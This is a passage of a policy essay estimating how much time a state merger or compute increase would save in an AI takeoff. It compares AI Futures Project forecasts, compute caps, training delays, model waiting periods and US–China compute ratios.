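A state jump would therefore matter most where AI's self-improvement is weakest. The calculation leaves out ordinary growth in compute, which would shorten all of these times. The AI Futures Model includes that growth but leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Lifland thinks that help could make a substantial difference within a year, which is one reason he puts the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at 60%, compared with 43% in the model.

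The latest version has better evidence for when takeoff might begin. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires. The original version relied on METR's measurements of time horizons. One new method uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the forecasters prefer, uses how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

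By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) thought takeoff was close. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. When they kept only the simulations that matched this figure, the median date for AI that could replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. Their own forecasts also put this milestone in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

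If they are right, a mobilization that began in January 2027 would have to work almost entirely with existing chips. Their forecast deserves some caution, because in August even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November below 4%. The model's earlier settings described 2026 poorly, but that error doesn't show that the new ones are right.

Under the simple formula, the faster pace also means that a one-time jump saves less time. If Anthropic's effective compute is growing at twice the recent rate of 1.7 OOMs a year, a tenfold jump saves three and a half months, and a 2.5-fold jump from a merger saves six weeks.

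### What slowdown proposals show about extra compute

The AI Futures Project has recently used its model mostly to study ways of slowing AI down, but the results can also help estimate what a state could gain by adding compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies limit how much of their compute they use to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

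If companies start at 64%, the cap cuts this compute by a factor of 4.3. With an exponent of 0.78, progress becomes about three times slower, so a one-year delay implies that the companies were about six months away. Multiplying their compute by 4.3 would then save only four months. With an exponent of 0.45, the companies were 13 months away and the increase would save six months. In both cases, the delay a government could cause by cutting compute is much longer than the time it could save by increasing compute by the same factor.

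The start date of a training run matters far less. Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the main training run) of its next model by six weeks while other research continues. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's modeling, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

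By the same reasoning, a government that used priority orders to start one training run six weeks early would probably gain only a few days. But the estimate is little help in predicting the effect of a merger or a spending jump, because Anthropic keeps all of its chips during the delay. It can still run experiments and improve its algorithms, which will benefit the next training run.

Delays in using finished models slow takeoff more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much better model for their own research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because the company has to wait again for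 each new model, but research continues with the previous model during each wait.

Lifland similarly estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and a 14-day wait by about four weeks.

### Where the models agree, and what they leave out

In all the models, more compute brings advanced AI closer, but a given number of extra chips saves less time the more chips a project already has. Compute also has to arrive before takeoff ends to affect it. The models differ mainly in how much software progress depends on compute, which is why estimates for a 2.5-fold merger range from five weeks to seven months in a one-year takeoff.

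These estimates all treat a merger or a spending jump as purely an increase in compute. They omit the staff who might leave, the incompatible chips, and the months managers might spend combining five organizations. By Greenblatt's formula, a project with 2.5 times the compute and half the research labor would be only 3% faster than the leading lab was before. If the merger also stopped most research for a month, the project could still be behind where the leading lab would have been without the merger at the end of a two-year takeoff.

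Secrecy could add as much time as the merger saves. A government project might have to review each new model for security before its own researchers could use it. A 60-day review would work like Amodei's waiting period and add about four months, while the merger would save four to seven months in a one-year takeoff. A two-week review would preserve most of the time saved. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different calculations, but it suggests that a state project's internal rules could affect takeoff speed as much as its chips do.

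The models also don't predict how a rival government would respond. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers what would happen if only China pooled its chips. Suppose the leading lab in each country has a fifth of its country's compute, so the American lab has nine times as much as the Chinese one. If China alone pools half of its chips in one project, the American advantage falls to 3.6 to 1. If the United States does the same, the ratio returns to nine to one, but each country's project has 2.5 times as much compute as its leading lab had before, which would speed up AI in both countries.

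A rival could also blockade Taiwan. If that cut off new chips for a year, the project would lose as much compute growth as it would gain from a merger that multiplied its compute by 2.5.
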